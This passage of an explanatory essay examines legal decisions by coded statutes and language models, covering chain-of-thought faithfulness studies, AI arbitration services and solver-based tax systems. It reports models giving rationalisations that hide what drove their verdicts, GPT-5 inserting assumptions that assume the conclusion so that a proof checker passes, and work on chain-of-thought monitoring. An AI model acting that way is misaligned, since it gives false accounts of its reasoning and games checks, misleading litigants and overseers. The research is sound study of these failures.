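Catala and DataLex keep, as far as possible, one coded rule for each provision of the statute, a practice known as isomorphism. Bench-Capon and Coenen explained in 1992 that one provision may become several coded rules if the programming language requires it, but one coded rule should never combine several provisions.

A programmer could replace the two Catala definitions above with a single line that sets the limit at $500,000 for qualifying couples and $250,000 for everyone else. The results would be the same, but the derivation could no longer cite (b)(2)(A) separately from (b)(1), and anyone comparing the code with the statute would have to work out which part of the line came from which provision. With separate rules, the derivation is a series of provisions that a lawyer can look up and dispute one at a time. The program can also show the relevant guidance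 and case law when a user has to decide whether a vague term applies.

Isomorphism makes updating easier too. Bench-Capon and Coenen were working on a program for compensation claims against British Coal, where they expected up to about 100 changes a year from court judgments, regulations, company policy, medical opinion and other sources. If each provision has its own rules, a programmer can find the rules a change affects and leave the rest alone. Bench-Capon and Coenen based this argument on their experience and acknowledged that one project couldn't prove it.

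Marek Sergot, the lead author of the nationality paper, objected that repeated amendments leave many statutes badly organised, and that code with the same structure will be badly organised too. Bench-Capon and Coenen replied that legislators will keep amending the original text, so a programmer who reorganised it would have to reinterpret it after every amendment. They made an exception for officials who work from a manual, whose code could follow the manual instead. That might suit the officials, but a claimant who appeals needs to know which provision of the statute the decision rests on.

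### Why don't benefit systems already give their rules as reasons?

Many of the programs that calculate taxes and benefits have always consisted of explicit rules, with no machine learning. They could all in principle print derivations like the one for Peter's citizenship, but few people could read the result. Merigoux and colleagues describe the French income tax program, which dates from 1990, as 80,000 lines in a language used nowhere else and another 6,000 lines of C. Only a handful of experts can audit it.

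The letter to the claimant is also usually a separate document. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, write that agencies rarely include the reasoning behind an automated decision in the explanation they send. They attribute this to layered regulations, frequent policy changes and procedures that combine automated screening with caseworkers' discretion. An agency's letters can therefore be unfaithful even when its program is faithful by construction, because that guarantee covers only the reasons the program used.

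Hidden rules make errors harder to challenge. Merigoux and colleagues mention that nearly a million Americans received the wrong pandemic relief payment, or none, because the tax service had coded the rules incorrectly. Diver cites a Child Poverty Action Group report on Universal Credit, Britain's main welfare benefit. The report found that the software's rules departed from the legislation and that staff couldn't work around the problem, for example by accepting a claim early when fairness called for it. But explicit rules did not prevent harm in Australia's automated Robodebt scheme.

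### Checking the letters with a solver

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tried to check whether the reasons in such letters comply with the law in CalFresh, California's food assistance program for people on low incomes. A county that approves, refuses, reduces or ends this assistance must send the applicant a notice stating the legal basis for the decision. They took 50 appeal decisions from a public database, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status, and extracted from each the reason given in the notice, the outcome and the facts.

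OpenAI's o1, a 2024 language model, translated California's regulations into logical rules, each with a reference to its source. It also translated the reasons in the notices. A solver then checked whether the rules, facts, reason and outcome could all be true together. If they couldn't, the solver returned a small set of conflicting rules that identified the provisions involved.

One case concerned a man in San Diego who lived alone. He earned $728.11 a month at a Target store and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, for a total of $2,678.41. The county ended his food assistance because his income was over the limit, which the researchers set at $2,082. The solver found no contradiction. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the same reason, the solver found a contradiction and traced it to the section on income limits.

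The researchers reversed the outcome of every case in this way, which gave them 100 tests.

| Subject | Correctly classified | Score for identifying the provision |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 100% | 0.83 |
| Residency | 100% | 0.79 |
| Resources | 100% | 0.72 |
| Student status | 90% | 0.64 |
| Income | 100% | 0.51 |

The last column applies only to the altered notices. A perfect score is 1, and the score falls if the solver misses the right provision or adds others. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report that the right provision was consistently in the set, so the low scores must come mostly from additions. If the solver returns $k$ provisions and exactly one is right, the score is

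$$\frac{2}{k+1}.$$

A score of 0.51 therefore corresponds to about three provisions, only one of which is correct. That could still save a lawyer time, but a claimant wouldn't learn from it exactly what went wrong.

The altered notices were easy to catch, so the high accuracy is less impressive than it looks. A notice that grants assistance *because* the applicant's income is too high contradicts itself, and a careful clerk would spot this without a solver. Real notices are more likely to contain a wrong limit or omit an exemption, errors the study didn't test for. The San Diego decision includes two income limits, $1,354 for ordinary one-person households and $2,082 for those in a special category. The man's income was above both, but for someone with $1,700 a month, the result would depend on which limit the program used.

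Even a perfect checker of this kind couldn't tell whether a reason was faithful. Given the two refusal letters from the heating-grant example, a solver would reject the woman's letter because her savings were under the limit. It would accept her neighbour's, although the scoring system had never used the limit. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla designed their check to test whether a notice legally justifies the outcome, whatever produced the decision. An agency that also wants its notices to be faithful could generate them from the derivation, as DataLex does with its reports.

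### Should the code have legal force?

If every agency and company has to code the law anyway, the government has good reason to do it once and publish the result. The OECD argues that a shared official version would reduce duplicated work and dependence on particular vendors. Mohun and Roberts want the publisher to vouch for the code and answer for any errors, since businesses can't safely rely on it otherwise. Mowbray and colleagues worry that if governments and large firms keep coded law to themselves, free legal advice services won't be able to use it or adapt it for their clients.

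The main objection is that any coded statute is only one reading of the statute. Diver reports that Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes, in their 2021 study *Legislation as Code for New Zealand*, see coded versions as interpretations of the law and not as translations. *Responsible automatically processable regulation*, by Guitton, Mayer and colleagues (2024), gives an example from British traffic rules, under which drivers should overtake only when there is a "suitable gap" ahead. Whoever writes the program has to choose how long the gap must be at a given speed and in given weather. The paper recommends that several people interpret such terms independently, agree on a reading if they can, and document any alternatives.

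Diver argues that code should never have legal effect, because only courts have the authority to settle what a statute means. If the code were the law and a judge had to fill a gap in it, the judge would write a decision in ordinary language. A programmer, probably one working for the government, would then have to interpret that decision to update the code, so the government would control what the ruling meant in practice.

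Enacting code as law can also make translation errors binding. The obvious translation of the British Nationality Act's rule on foundlings denied citizenship to a foundling whose parents were unknown. Sergot's group could recognise this as a mistake because the Act itself was the law. If Parliament had enacted the code instead, the refusal would have been legally correct, and the child would have had no other text to rely on.

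An official version without legal force avoids that danger and keeps most of the benefits, so it seems the better choice. But it still gives the government's reading of the statute a large practical advantage. The OECD stresses that coded law does not itself decide individual cases, but agencies can build systems on it that do. The government's reading then applies to everyone who doesn't appeal, and people who never see the derivation may not realise they could argue for another.

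## Does a language model's visible reasoning decide its verdict?

Coded statutes need people to write the code and enter the facts. A language model can start from the statute and the case file in ordinary English, and many current models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. This visible reasoning often reads much like the proof that the nationality program printed for Peter. It goes through the legal conditions, compares them with the facts and draws a conclusion. Because it comes before the verdict, it also seems safe from the realist charge.

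### How written reasoning can affect an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. It chooses each token by running a fixed number of calculations on all the text so far, including the user's question and the model's own reasoning. If the model has already written that a claimant's £4,000 in savings is under the limit, its later calculations can use that result. If a problem takes more successive steps than fit into the calculations for one token, the model has to write down intermediate results to solve it.

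In the notation of Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, a model that receives a question $q$ writes a series of reasoning steps $C$ and then an answer $a$. The probability of a particular answer is therefore

$$P(a \mid q, C).$$

The answer can depend on $C$, but it can also depend directly on $q$. In a legal case, $q$ contains the whole file, so the answer can depend on something in the file that does not appear in the reasoning. This could not happen with the program that applied the heating-grant conditions, because it used only those three conditions.

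Suppose the council gives the woman's file to a language model. The earlier refusal in the file might bias the model's calculations towards refusing her again before it writes anything. It might then write that she is 70, that her savings are under the limit, and that her flat, in a block with a warden, counts as a care home. The refusal follows from these reasons, so they pass the recomputation test. But if the file hadn't mentioned the earlier refusal, the model might have classified the same flat as her own home.

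Training doesn't ensure that a model's visible reasoning decides its verdict. Shen and colleagues point out that developers train models mainly to get the right answer, with little emphasis on whether the reasoning reflects how the model got there. A model that takes a shortcut to the right answer and writes a plausible argument for it earns the same reward as one that reaches the answer by following the argument.

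A developer could block the second route by having another program decide from the written reasoning alone, without seeing the file. Systems that join a language model to a solver do something like this. Even then, a tendency toward one verdict might have influenced what the model wrote.

People affected by a verdict may not see the model's original reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of the controls that AI developers document, OpenAI gives users summaries of its models' reasoning rather than the reasoning itself. Anthropic can return the full text or a summary, but some of its models leave the reasoning out by default. Like a plain-language version of a derivation, a summary can differ from the original.

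### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, describes two of the first experiments on this question, both from 2023. Miles Turpin and colleagues put biasing features into prompts and found that models rarely mentioned these features, even when the features changed the answer. Tamera Lanham and colleagues altered the models' reasoning to measure how much its steps affected the answer, and found that models can reach an answer before writing the reasoning meant to support it.

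In many later experiments, researchers ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. Since the hint apparently caused the switch, faithful reasoning should acknowledge it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did so in only 39% of these cases.

Young investigated how much such figures depend on the method of counting. The data were 10,276 cases in which 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) had switched to the hinted answer. Young applied three methods to the same cases:

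- A search for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested", found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 74.4% of cases.
- The same search, with a panel of three language models to judge the cases it missed, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

For DeepSeek-R1, the second method gave 94.8% and the third gave 74.8%. Both are well above the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported, but their study also used different prompts and a different version of the model. The ranking of models also depended on the method. Qwen3.5-27B came first by the second and seventh by the third.

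The last two methods disagreed most about hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people. The panel method counted 97.3% of these as acknowledged, and Claude counted 53.9%. A model can write that a professor suggested B and then argue for B as if the suggestion had played no part. That counts as faithful only if a mention is enough, and in law it shouldn't be. If an arbitrator mentions in passing that the defendant is a large company, the defendant still hasn't learned that its size changed the outcome.

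Shen and colleagues had two experts read more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning by four models on logic, mathematics, biology and general facts. The experts judged about a third of them unfaithful. Based on their counts, the share was 23% when the model's answer was right and 52% when it was wrong. About four in ten of the unfaithful pieces were post-hoc rationalisations, and nearly all the rest had steps that didn't really connect with the question or the answer.

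These are estimates, because nobody can directly observe how a model reached its answer. The experts had to rely on clues in the text, such as skipped steps, and a fluent rationalisation might not contain any.

### What happens when the law changes?

Unlike the experiments above, *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested legal decisions, using seven open-weight models and European and American legal material. The researchers instructed the models to reason step by step, name the legal authority they relied on, and end with a verdict. They then replaced the authority with an unrelated one, keeping the facts of each case the same. This is a form of the change test, because a verdict that rests on the authority should often change when the authority does.

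| Material | Original authority | Replacement | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights cases | Article 8, on private and family life | Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment | 31.0% to 58.6% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | Criminal procedure, as the topic of the case | Economic activity | 30.0% to 76.7% |
| Non-disclosure agreements (ContractNLI) | Clause on notice of compelled disclosure | Clause against solicitation | 43.3% to 50.0% |
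| Excerpts from US decisions (CaseHOLD) | Name of a precedent | "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0% to 21.7% |

The ranges run from the least to the most sensitive model. In a hypothetical case from Sadhu and colleagues, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. A model that applies the law should find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3. The Supreme Court task uses the same method but is less like a real legal decision, because a topic isn't an authority.

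The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers, but the prompt had told them to name it, and they usually just repeated it in their opening sentence. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is poor evidence that the verdict depends on it.

### When an unchanged verdict is correct

The table's percentages are easy to misread because a perfect model wouldn't score 100%. Suppose a man complains that his trial took nine years. His complaint concerns neither his private life nor inhuman treatment, so a model is right to find no violation of either article.

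This makes a large difference in the contract task. The two clauses had different right answers in only 12 of the 30 agreements, so a perfect model would have changed its verdict in 40% of them. The models changed theirs in 43.3% to 50%, which is slightly too often.

Sadhu and colleagues therefore also tested cases in which the two right answers differ, so a model must change its verdict to get both right. On contracts, every model's score rose, to between 50% and 66.7%. On the court cases, three of the five models tested scored higher and two scored lower in each court.

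Even in these cases, an unchanged verdict doesn't show that a model ignored the authority, since it may have tried to apply it and made a mistake. A rough calculation shows how much mistakes could explain. Suppose that a model answers each question correctly with probability $p$ and that its errors are independent. Its verdict changes if it gets both questions right or both wrong, which happens with probability

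$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Qwen3-8B was right about 76.7% of the contracts, so its verdict should change in about 64% of the cases with different right answers. It changed in 67%. The next table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed in such cases and, in brackets, the percentage that this formula predicts from each model's accuracy on the original questions.

| Model | European court | US Supreme Court | Contracts |
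|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48 (80) | 33 (72) | 67 (64) |
| Qwen3-14B | 52 (72) | 37 (61) | 67 (61) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53 (57) | 52 (87) | 50 (51) |
| Llama-3-8B | 21 (50) | 47 (61) | 64 (61) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43 (56) | 67 (72) | 67 (64) |

On contracts, ordinary mistakes are enough to explain the results. On the court cases, every model changed its verdict less often than its mistakes would predict, sometimes much less often. This is the strongest sign in the study that something other than the named authority settled many of the verdicts. It isn't conclusive, because the models may have been less accurate about the replacement authorities than about the original ones.

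The CaseHOLD result is weaker evidence, although its percentages are the lowest. In this task, a model fills a gap in an excerpt from a court decision by choosing among five statements of a precedent's ruling. The researchers changed only the precedent's name. The rest of the excerpt is often enough to identify the right statement, so a careful lawyer would probably have picked the same one under either name. Sadhu and colleagues accept that this test can't distinguish a citation the model ignored from one that was redundant.

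### Instability, timing and size

Some verdicts changed for reasons unrelated to the law. When the researchers reworded the question about Article 8 without changing its meaning, between 13.8% and 23.3% of verdicts changed. Replacing the article changed many more, so the models were responding to more than the wording. On the European cases, replacing it with a placeholder that had no legal standing changed more of the two Qwen models' verdicts than a real article did. This result is hard to interpret, because nobody can violate a provision that doesn't exist, so a model that finds "no violation" of it is right.

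Sadhu and colleagues also tried to find out when each model settled on its verdict. At the end of every sentence, they used the model's internal state to estimate which verdict it was heading for. If $\ell_i$ is the estimate after sentence $i$ and $n$ is the last sentence, the model commits at

$$t^* = \min\{\, i : \ell_j = \ell_n \text{ for all } j \ge i \,\},$$

the first sentence after which the estimate never changes again.

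No model committed to a verdict before it first named the authority. But the models named it in their opening sentence, and the first estimate comes at the end of that sentence, so the method could hardly have detected an earlier commitment. After committing, the models named the authority again in only 20% to 70% of the European cases. Sadhu and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, that the models first recite the authority as boilerplate and then decide mostly on the facts. It remains a hypothesis because a model could use an authority without repeating its name.

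The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, changed its verdict in 40% of the European cases, about the same as the smaller ones, and in 76.7% of the Supreme Court cases, more than any other. A 14-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained for legal reasoning was no more sensitive overall than the general models, although Sadhu and colleagues had to use an approximate copy of it. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.)

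Each test had only 30 cases, so all these figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Llama-3.1-8B's score of 58.6% on the European cases runs from 41.4% to 75.9%. Most of the differences between models could be due to chance. None of the models has more than 70 billion parameters, and all are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which might do better or worse.

The experiment also changes the question and lets the model write new reasoning, so it doesn't directly test whether the verdict depends on the written reasoning. Oleg Somov and colleagues tested this more directly in 2026. According to Sadhu and colleagues, Somov's team altered an intermediate step, gave it back to the model and asked again. Across 12 models, the answers often didn't change.

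### The case for visible reasoning

One defence of visible reasoning is that it can be faithful without being complete. Suppose a hint points to B, and the model therefore looks for an argument for B, finds one that seems sound, and accepts it. That argument did produce the answer, and the visible reasoning reports it accurately but omits the hint that prompted the search. Human judges also leave out such influences, like which side's brief they read first. On this view, many failures in the hint experiments are omissions, and calling the whole text a rationalisation is too harsh.

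That is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", but it would do little to reassure a losing party. The hint experiments count only cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. If the woman's earlier refusal led the model to look for grounds to refuse her, she would want to know, even if the model then really did follow the argument it found.

A better defence is that written reasoning contributes to a model's answers on hard problems. Qwen3, for example, judged distinctions between trade secret cases far better with reasoning than without it, so the text, or the process of writing it, must have contributed heavily to those answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* likewise reports that reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues,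 2025) recommends that developers use this kind of monitoring alongside other safety methods, but acknowledges that it is imperfect and that changes in how developers build models could undermine it.

But visible reasoning has to be more reliable for a litigant than for a safety monitor. A monitor that catches most misbehaviour is valuable even if some of the reasoning it reads is misleading, whereas a litigant has only one case and needs the reasons given in it to be the ones that decided it.

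Visible reasoning is most likely to affect a model's answer when a problem takes many steps, and a lot of legal disputes don't. It is hard for a lawyer to decide whether a flat in a sheltered block is a care home, but a model can answer in one word. It may not need any reasoning it writes first to reach that answer.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, and *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), from OpenAI, both found that more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

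### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it. The American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit provider, launched an "AI Arbitrator" in November 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses, and only if both parties agree to use it (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025).

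The association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the procedure:

1. The parties submit their arguments and evidence. The system summarises them, and the parties correct any mistakes.
2. The system analyses the key issues, and a human arbitrator gives feedback on the analyses.
3. The system drafts an award.
4. The human arbitrator revises the draft as needed and issues the award.

The association presents this as more transparent than ordinary arbitration. In *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration's Future*, it reports the view of Bridget McCormack, then its president, that AI systems can "show their work" in ways that people can't. This is true of a system like DataLex, which can print the rules it applied. But the draft in the association's system comes from "structured prompts and conversational AI", according to the law firm Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator*, and Mayer Brown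 (2025), another law firm, describes several AI agents working together. So language models write the analyses, and the proposed outcome may or may not depend on them. The association's descriptions give the order of the steps but include no test of whether a different analysis would have led to a different award.

The association trained the system on its own past construction awards. If Hutcheson was right about how judges work, arbitrators wrote the reasons in those awards after they had made up their minds. A system trained on the awards can learn which outcomes go with which facts, and how to write reasons that suit an outcome, without learning to decide by those reasons.

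The parties also can't see the system's analyses of the key issues or its draft award, only the summaries of their own submissions. The reasons they receive come from the human arbitrator, who may have agreed with the draft, rewritten it, or signed it because it looked professional.

The association's Resolution Simulator uses the same technology to predict, before anyone files a case, how an arbitrator might analyse it. In principle, a party could submit two versions of a dispute that differ in one fact and see whether the predicted outcome changes. This would be a change test on the facts, but of a prediction rather than an actual award.

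There has been little real use to study. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) says the system had not issued an award by March 2026. That month, Simson's *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that many lawyers were reluctant to be the first to use it. The association advertises decisions that are 20% to 25% faster and at least 35% cheaper, but those figures come from early testing. It published them in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* in October 2025, before the launch.

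A scholar quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* doubts that American courts would enforce an award without a human signature. A Canadian court has set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no telltale errors, such as invented cases.

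### Arbitrus

Arbitrus.ai, a private American service, reaches its verdict before a language model writes the reasons, according to *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025), a paper by two of the service's founders and a co-author.

Arbitrus first converts the parties' submissions into features, which are inputs that a statistical program can use. Several classifiers (programs trained to sort cases into categories) then vote for one of four outcomes: the plaintiff wins, the defendant wins, each side wins in part, or the case ends some other way, such as by dismissal. Each vote counts in proportion to that classifier's accuracy. In simplified form, the score of outcome $k$ is

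$$S(k) = \sum_{m \,\text{votes for}\, k} w_m,$$

where $w_m$ is the weight of classifier $m$. Suppose one classifier with a weight of 0.8 votes for the plaintiff, and two with weights of 0.7 and 0.6 vote for the defendant. The defendant wins by 1.3 to 0.8.

The system passes this result to language models, which look up similar cases and write an opinion explaining it. Gandall and colleagues say openly that "our system produces results ex ante the reasoning". The arrangement is the same as the council's scoring system and its letters, but with better legal research. The design has no step at which a precedent found by the language models could change the classifiers' vote, even if it clearly favoured the plaintiff. A human reviewer could send the case back, but the founders planned to phase out these reviews once the system had proved itself with a new client.

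Gandall and colleagues tested Arbitrus on 100 invented disputes. They found no made-up material, no incomplete answers and only two sources that did not support the text. These checks are useful, but a well-researched opinion for the losing side would pass them too.

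## Can a language model be bound to a verdict that a solver derives?

Arbitrus computes a verdict and then has language models explain it. In other researchers' systems, a language model first translates the facts of a case, and sometimes the law, into logical statements, and a solver then derives the verdict from them.

For the heating grant, the model would read the woman's file and write three statements:

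```
age = 70
savings = 4000
lives_at_home = true
```

The solver would compare these with the three conditions and pay the grant. Let $q$ be the file, $F$ the model's statements about the facts, and $R$ the coded rules. The solver $S$ then gives the answer

$$a = S(R, F).$$

Here, $q$ can affect the answer only through $F$, whereas when a model reasons in prose, its answer can depend directly on $q$, whatever reasons it has written.

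Only the step from $R$ and $F$ to $a$ is faithful by construction. A model biased by the woman's earlier refusal can still write `lives_at_home = false` when it translates $q$ into $F$, and the solver will then derive a refusal. The design confines this bias to a short list of statements that she can read and dispute. If the model also writes $R$, the guarantee is weaker, because the verdict then follows only from the model's version of the law.

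### A hundred tax cases

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) compares both versions of the design with a model that answers directly. The comparison uses nine sections of the US tax code, lightly edited to remove ambiguity, and 100 short invented cases in which the task is to calculate how much tax someone owes. Experts had already translated the statutes and the cases into Prolog by hand.

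In the direct method, the model read the statutes and the case and calculated the tax itself. In the second method, it wrote a Prolog program containing the relevant law and the facts, and Prolog calculated the tax. In the third method, experts had already coded the law by hand, and the model translated only the facts. It used as examples the five most similar other cases, along with the experts' translations of them.

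The table gives the results for two OpenAI models. An answer counts as right if it matches the correct tax to the nearest dollar.

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5, encodes law and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5, hand-coded law and examples | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, encodes law and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 |
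| GPT-4.1, hand-coded law and examples | 87 | 8 | 5 |

When GPT-5 had to encode everything, it gave fewer wrong answers mainly because it gave fewer answers. About 20% of those it did give were wrong, compared with 24% for the direct method. With the hand-coded law, that share fell to about 9%. (OpenAI's o3 did gain from encoding everything, going from 56 right answers to 75.)

The hand-coded law gives the correct tax in all 100 cases if the facts are in the right form. GPT-5's nine wrong answers in the third method must therefore come from its translation of the facts, even though the cases were only a few sentences long and written to be clear.

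Models trained to reason at length were worse at this translation than ordinary chat models. With the hand-coded law, DeepSeek-V3 got 78 cases right, while DeepSeek-R1, built from the same base model, got 40 right and declined 44. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that reasoning models try to imitate the calculation Prolog will do, when they only need to put the facts into the right form.

The design's main legal attraction is that an auditor can inspect the program afterwards. Jurayj and colleagues write that the decision is sure to have been "achieved by the path which the logic program articulates", and point out that a language model's visible reasoning does not guarantee this.

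### What refusal buys

The systems with a solver decline a case if the program fails to run or takes more than ten seconds. This catches broken programs but not programs that run without error on the wrong facts.

Jurayj and colleagues therefore added a stricter rule, under which the system answers only if two separate attempts agree. When GPT-4.1's direct answer had to match its answer from the hand-coded law, the system got 47 cases right and none wrong, and declined 53. The direct answer could only block the solver's verdict, not replace it, so every verdict the system gave still came from the derivation.

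This works well only if the two methods differ. When GPT-4.1 answered directly twice, the two attempts agreed on a wrong answer in 13 cases. A model that misreads a sentence once is likely to misread it the same way again.

Luck may have contributed to the perfect score, since it was the only one among 30 combinations of models and methods. Even if only this combination had been tested, 47 correct answers in a row wouldn't rule out a sizeable error rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors is $(1-p)^{47}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 6%.

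Used alone, the hand-coded method gave GPT-4.1 87 right answers and eight wrong ones. The agreement rule removed the eight errors but also about 40 correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake costs. Jurayj and colleagues estimated this for a company that offers tax advice and pays for its own errors. They counted each refusal as a $270 cost, the average amount Americans spend on filing their taxes. Overstating the tax costs the full excess, and a large understatement costs a 20% penalty.

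On that basis, the company would have to charge $143.10 per customer for the version of GPT-4.1 that made no errors, all of it to cover refusals. Without the agreement rule, the charge would be $247.99. GPT-5 with the hand-coded law was the cheapest at $15.78, of which $13.50 covers its five refusals. Its nine wrong answers add only $2.28, partly because the formula ignores understatements of up to $5,000. That may be sensible for an insurer, but an answer that is $4,000 too low is still legally wrong.

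In a court or benefits office, refusal would mean passing the case to a person, so the guarantee about reasons would cover only the cases the system accepted. Since wordier cases were more likely to go wrong, a system with good refusal rules would probably refuse cases from people with complicated lives more often. Those people would wait longer and get ordinary human reasons for the decision. The derivation can't explain the refusal to them either, since the system may have refused only because a second attempt gave a different result.

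### When the model also writes the law

The third method requires people to code the statute first, which is slow. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do without that code on 6,232 problems about tax, airline baggage, immigration and housing. On the 35 hardest tax cases, the best result was 44.4%, from o3 writing its own Prolog. Many of the failed programs ran without errors but gave the wrong answer. Across the benchmark, models that wrote programs declined to answer more often than models that answered directly, but were wrong less often.

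A rival approach, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), puts the statute in a file and lets the model search it, read passages and run calculations as it sees fit, without a solver. On the hard tax cases, GPT-5.2's score rose from 30% to 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 36% to 54%, but weaker models did worse. The model still writes the final answer itself, and nothing requires that answer to follow from the passages it looked up.

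By October 2026, language models could encode some kinds of law far better. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had them translate American tax forms and their official instructions into a program of more than 10,000 lines, with a separate function for each box that requires a calculation. The system ran the program on completed tax returns, compared every box with the correct figure, and asked the model to rewrite any function that gave a wrong result. The researchers then tested the finished program on returns that accountants had written independently.

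GPT-6 completed 38% of the test returns correctly when it worked directly from the instructions, and 66% when it could also search the web. When it translated the forms into code in a single attempt, the code completed 95% correctly, and all of them after repairs. But Claude Opus 5.5 did worse with the same repair method (85%) than with ordinary debugging of the whole program (95%).

Encoding the rules in advance has another advantage, which these scores don't measure. The model finishes the encoding before any real taxpayer's data arrive, so it can't bend a rule to suit a particular person, whereas a model that writes new rules for each case has access to the person's file as it writes them.

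Still, a perfect test score doesn't prove that the program is correct. A program contains branches, such as separate calculations for married and single people, and each tax return uses only the branches that apply to it. The returns used for repairs reached 44% of the branches, and the test returns reached about 73%. An error in a branch that no return reached would have gone unnoticed.

Han and colleagues also picked 50 boxes at random from Claude Opus 5.5's program and tried to prove that the code for each always gives the same result as code written by people. They succeeded for 43. Six of the other seven contained mistakes by Claude, and one exposed a mistake in the human code, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

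Tax forms are also much easier to encode than statutes, because the tax authority has already interpreted the statute and broken it down into steps that ordinary people can follow. A model that translates "subtract line 12 from line 11" doesn't have to decide what counts as income.

### Can anyone check the translation?

A solver checks what follows from a set of statements, not whether they match the original text. A model could therefore obtain any verdict by adding a convenient statement. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) investigated whether models do this, using 303 general logic problems and a program that checks proofs.

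GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 rarely cheated when they wrote the translation and the proof together, even though the researchers told them which answer to prove, once "true" and once "false" for each problem. When the models couldn't prove the required answer honestly, they usually reported failure.

The results were worse when one stage translated the problem and a second stage had to prove the answer without altering the translation. In 107 runs, GPT-5 added assumptions at the second stage. More than half of these assumed the conclusion. Another 12 contradicted the existing statements, which is just as bad because any conclusion can be proved from a contradiction. GPT-5 tended to add assumptions after it had tried and failed to prove the answer without them.

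This kind of cheating is easy to catch by comparing the two versions. It is also easy to prevent by having ordinary software supply the original statements to the solver, so the model cannot change them. DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to catch because they were in the original translation. In one problem, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and another language model that Kim and colleagues used as a checker missed the error.

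*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes a way to check a model's encoding of a rule without a correct encoding to compare it with. A model encodes the rule, translates the code back into English, and then encodes that English version without seeing the original. A solver compares the two encodings by searching for a situation in which they give different results. If it finds one, the meaning changed at some step, and a model tries to identify and repair that step.

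The check was tried on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Rules that still failed after repairs were 1.4 to 2.5 times as likely to show a change in meaning when a separate test compared the original English with the version translated back. So the check is informative, but it misses errors that survive the round trip.

The heating grant shows how that can happen. Suppose the model encodes "savings under £5,000" as

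$$\text{savings} \le 5000.$$

It translates this back as "savings of no more than £5,000" and encodes that sentence as $\text{savings} \le 5000$ again. The two encodings are identical, so the rule passes. A claimant with exactly £5,000 would receive a grant she isn't entitled to, and the derivation would be valid.

### A conclusion the solver withholds

Even when a translation is accurate, the solver sometimes doesn't reach the conclusion a lawyer would. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. Each problem pairs a clause with a claim about the agreement, and the task is to decide whether the clause establishes the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

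One clause allows the recipient to use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The claim is that the recipient may not use it for purposes the agreement doesn't state. Many lawyers would accept the claim, since such agreements usually state why the parties are sharing information.

To see why the solver doesn't, let $U(x)$ mean that the recipient may use the information for purpose $x$, $D(x)$ that the other party disclosed it for that purpose, and $A(x)$ that the agreement states that purpose. The clause and the claim then become

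$$\text{clause: } \forall x\,\bigl(U(x) \to D(x)\bigr), \qquad \text{claim: } \forall x\,\bigl(U(x) \to A(x)\bigr).$$

The solver searches for a situation in which the clause is true and the claim is false, and finds one. Suppose the agreement mentions only a possible supply contract, but the owner later discloses figures so that the recipient can consider a merger. Using the figures to assess the merger satisfies the clause, because the owner disclosed them for that purpose. It doesn't fit the claim, because the agreement never mentions a merger. The solver therefore returns "neither".

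The missing assumption is that the agreement states every purpose for which a party discloses information:

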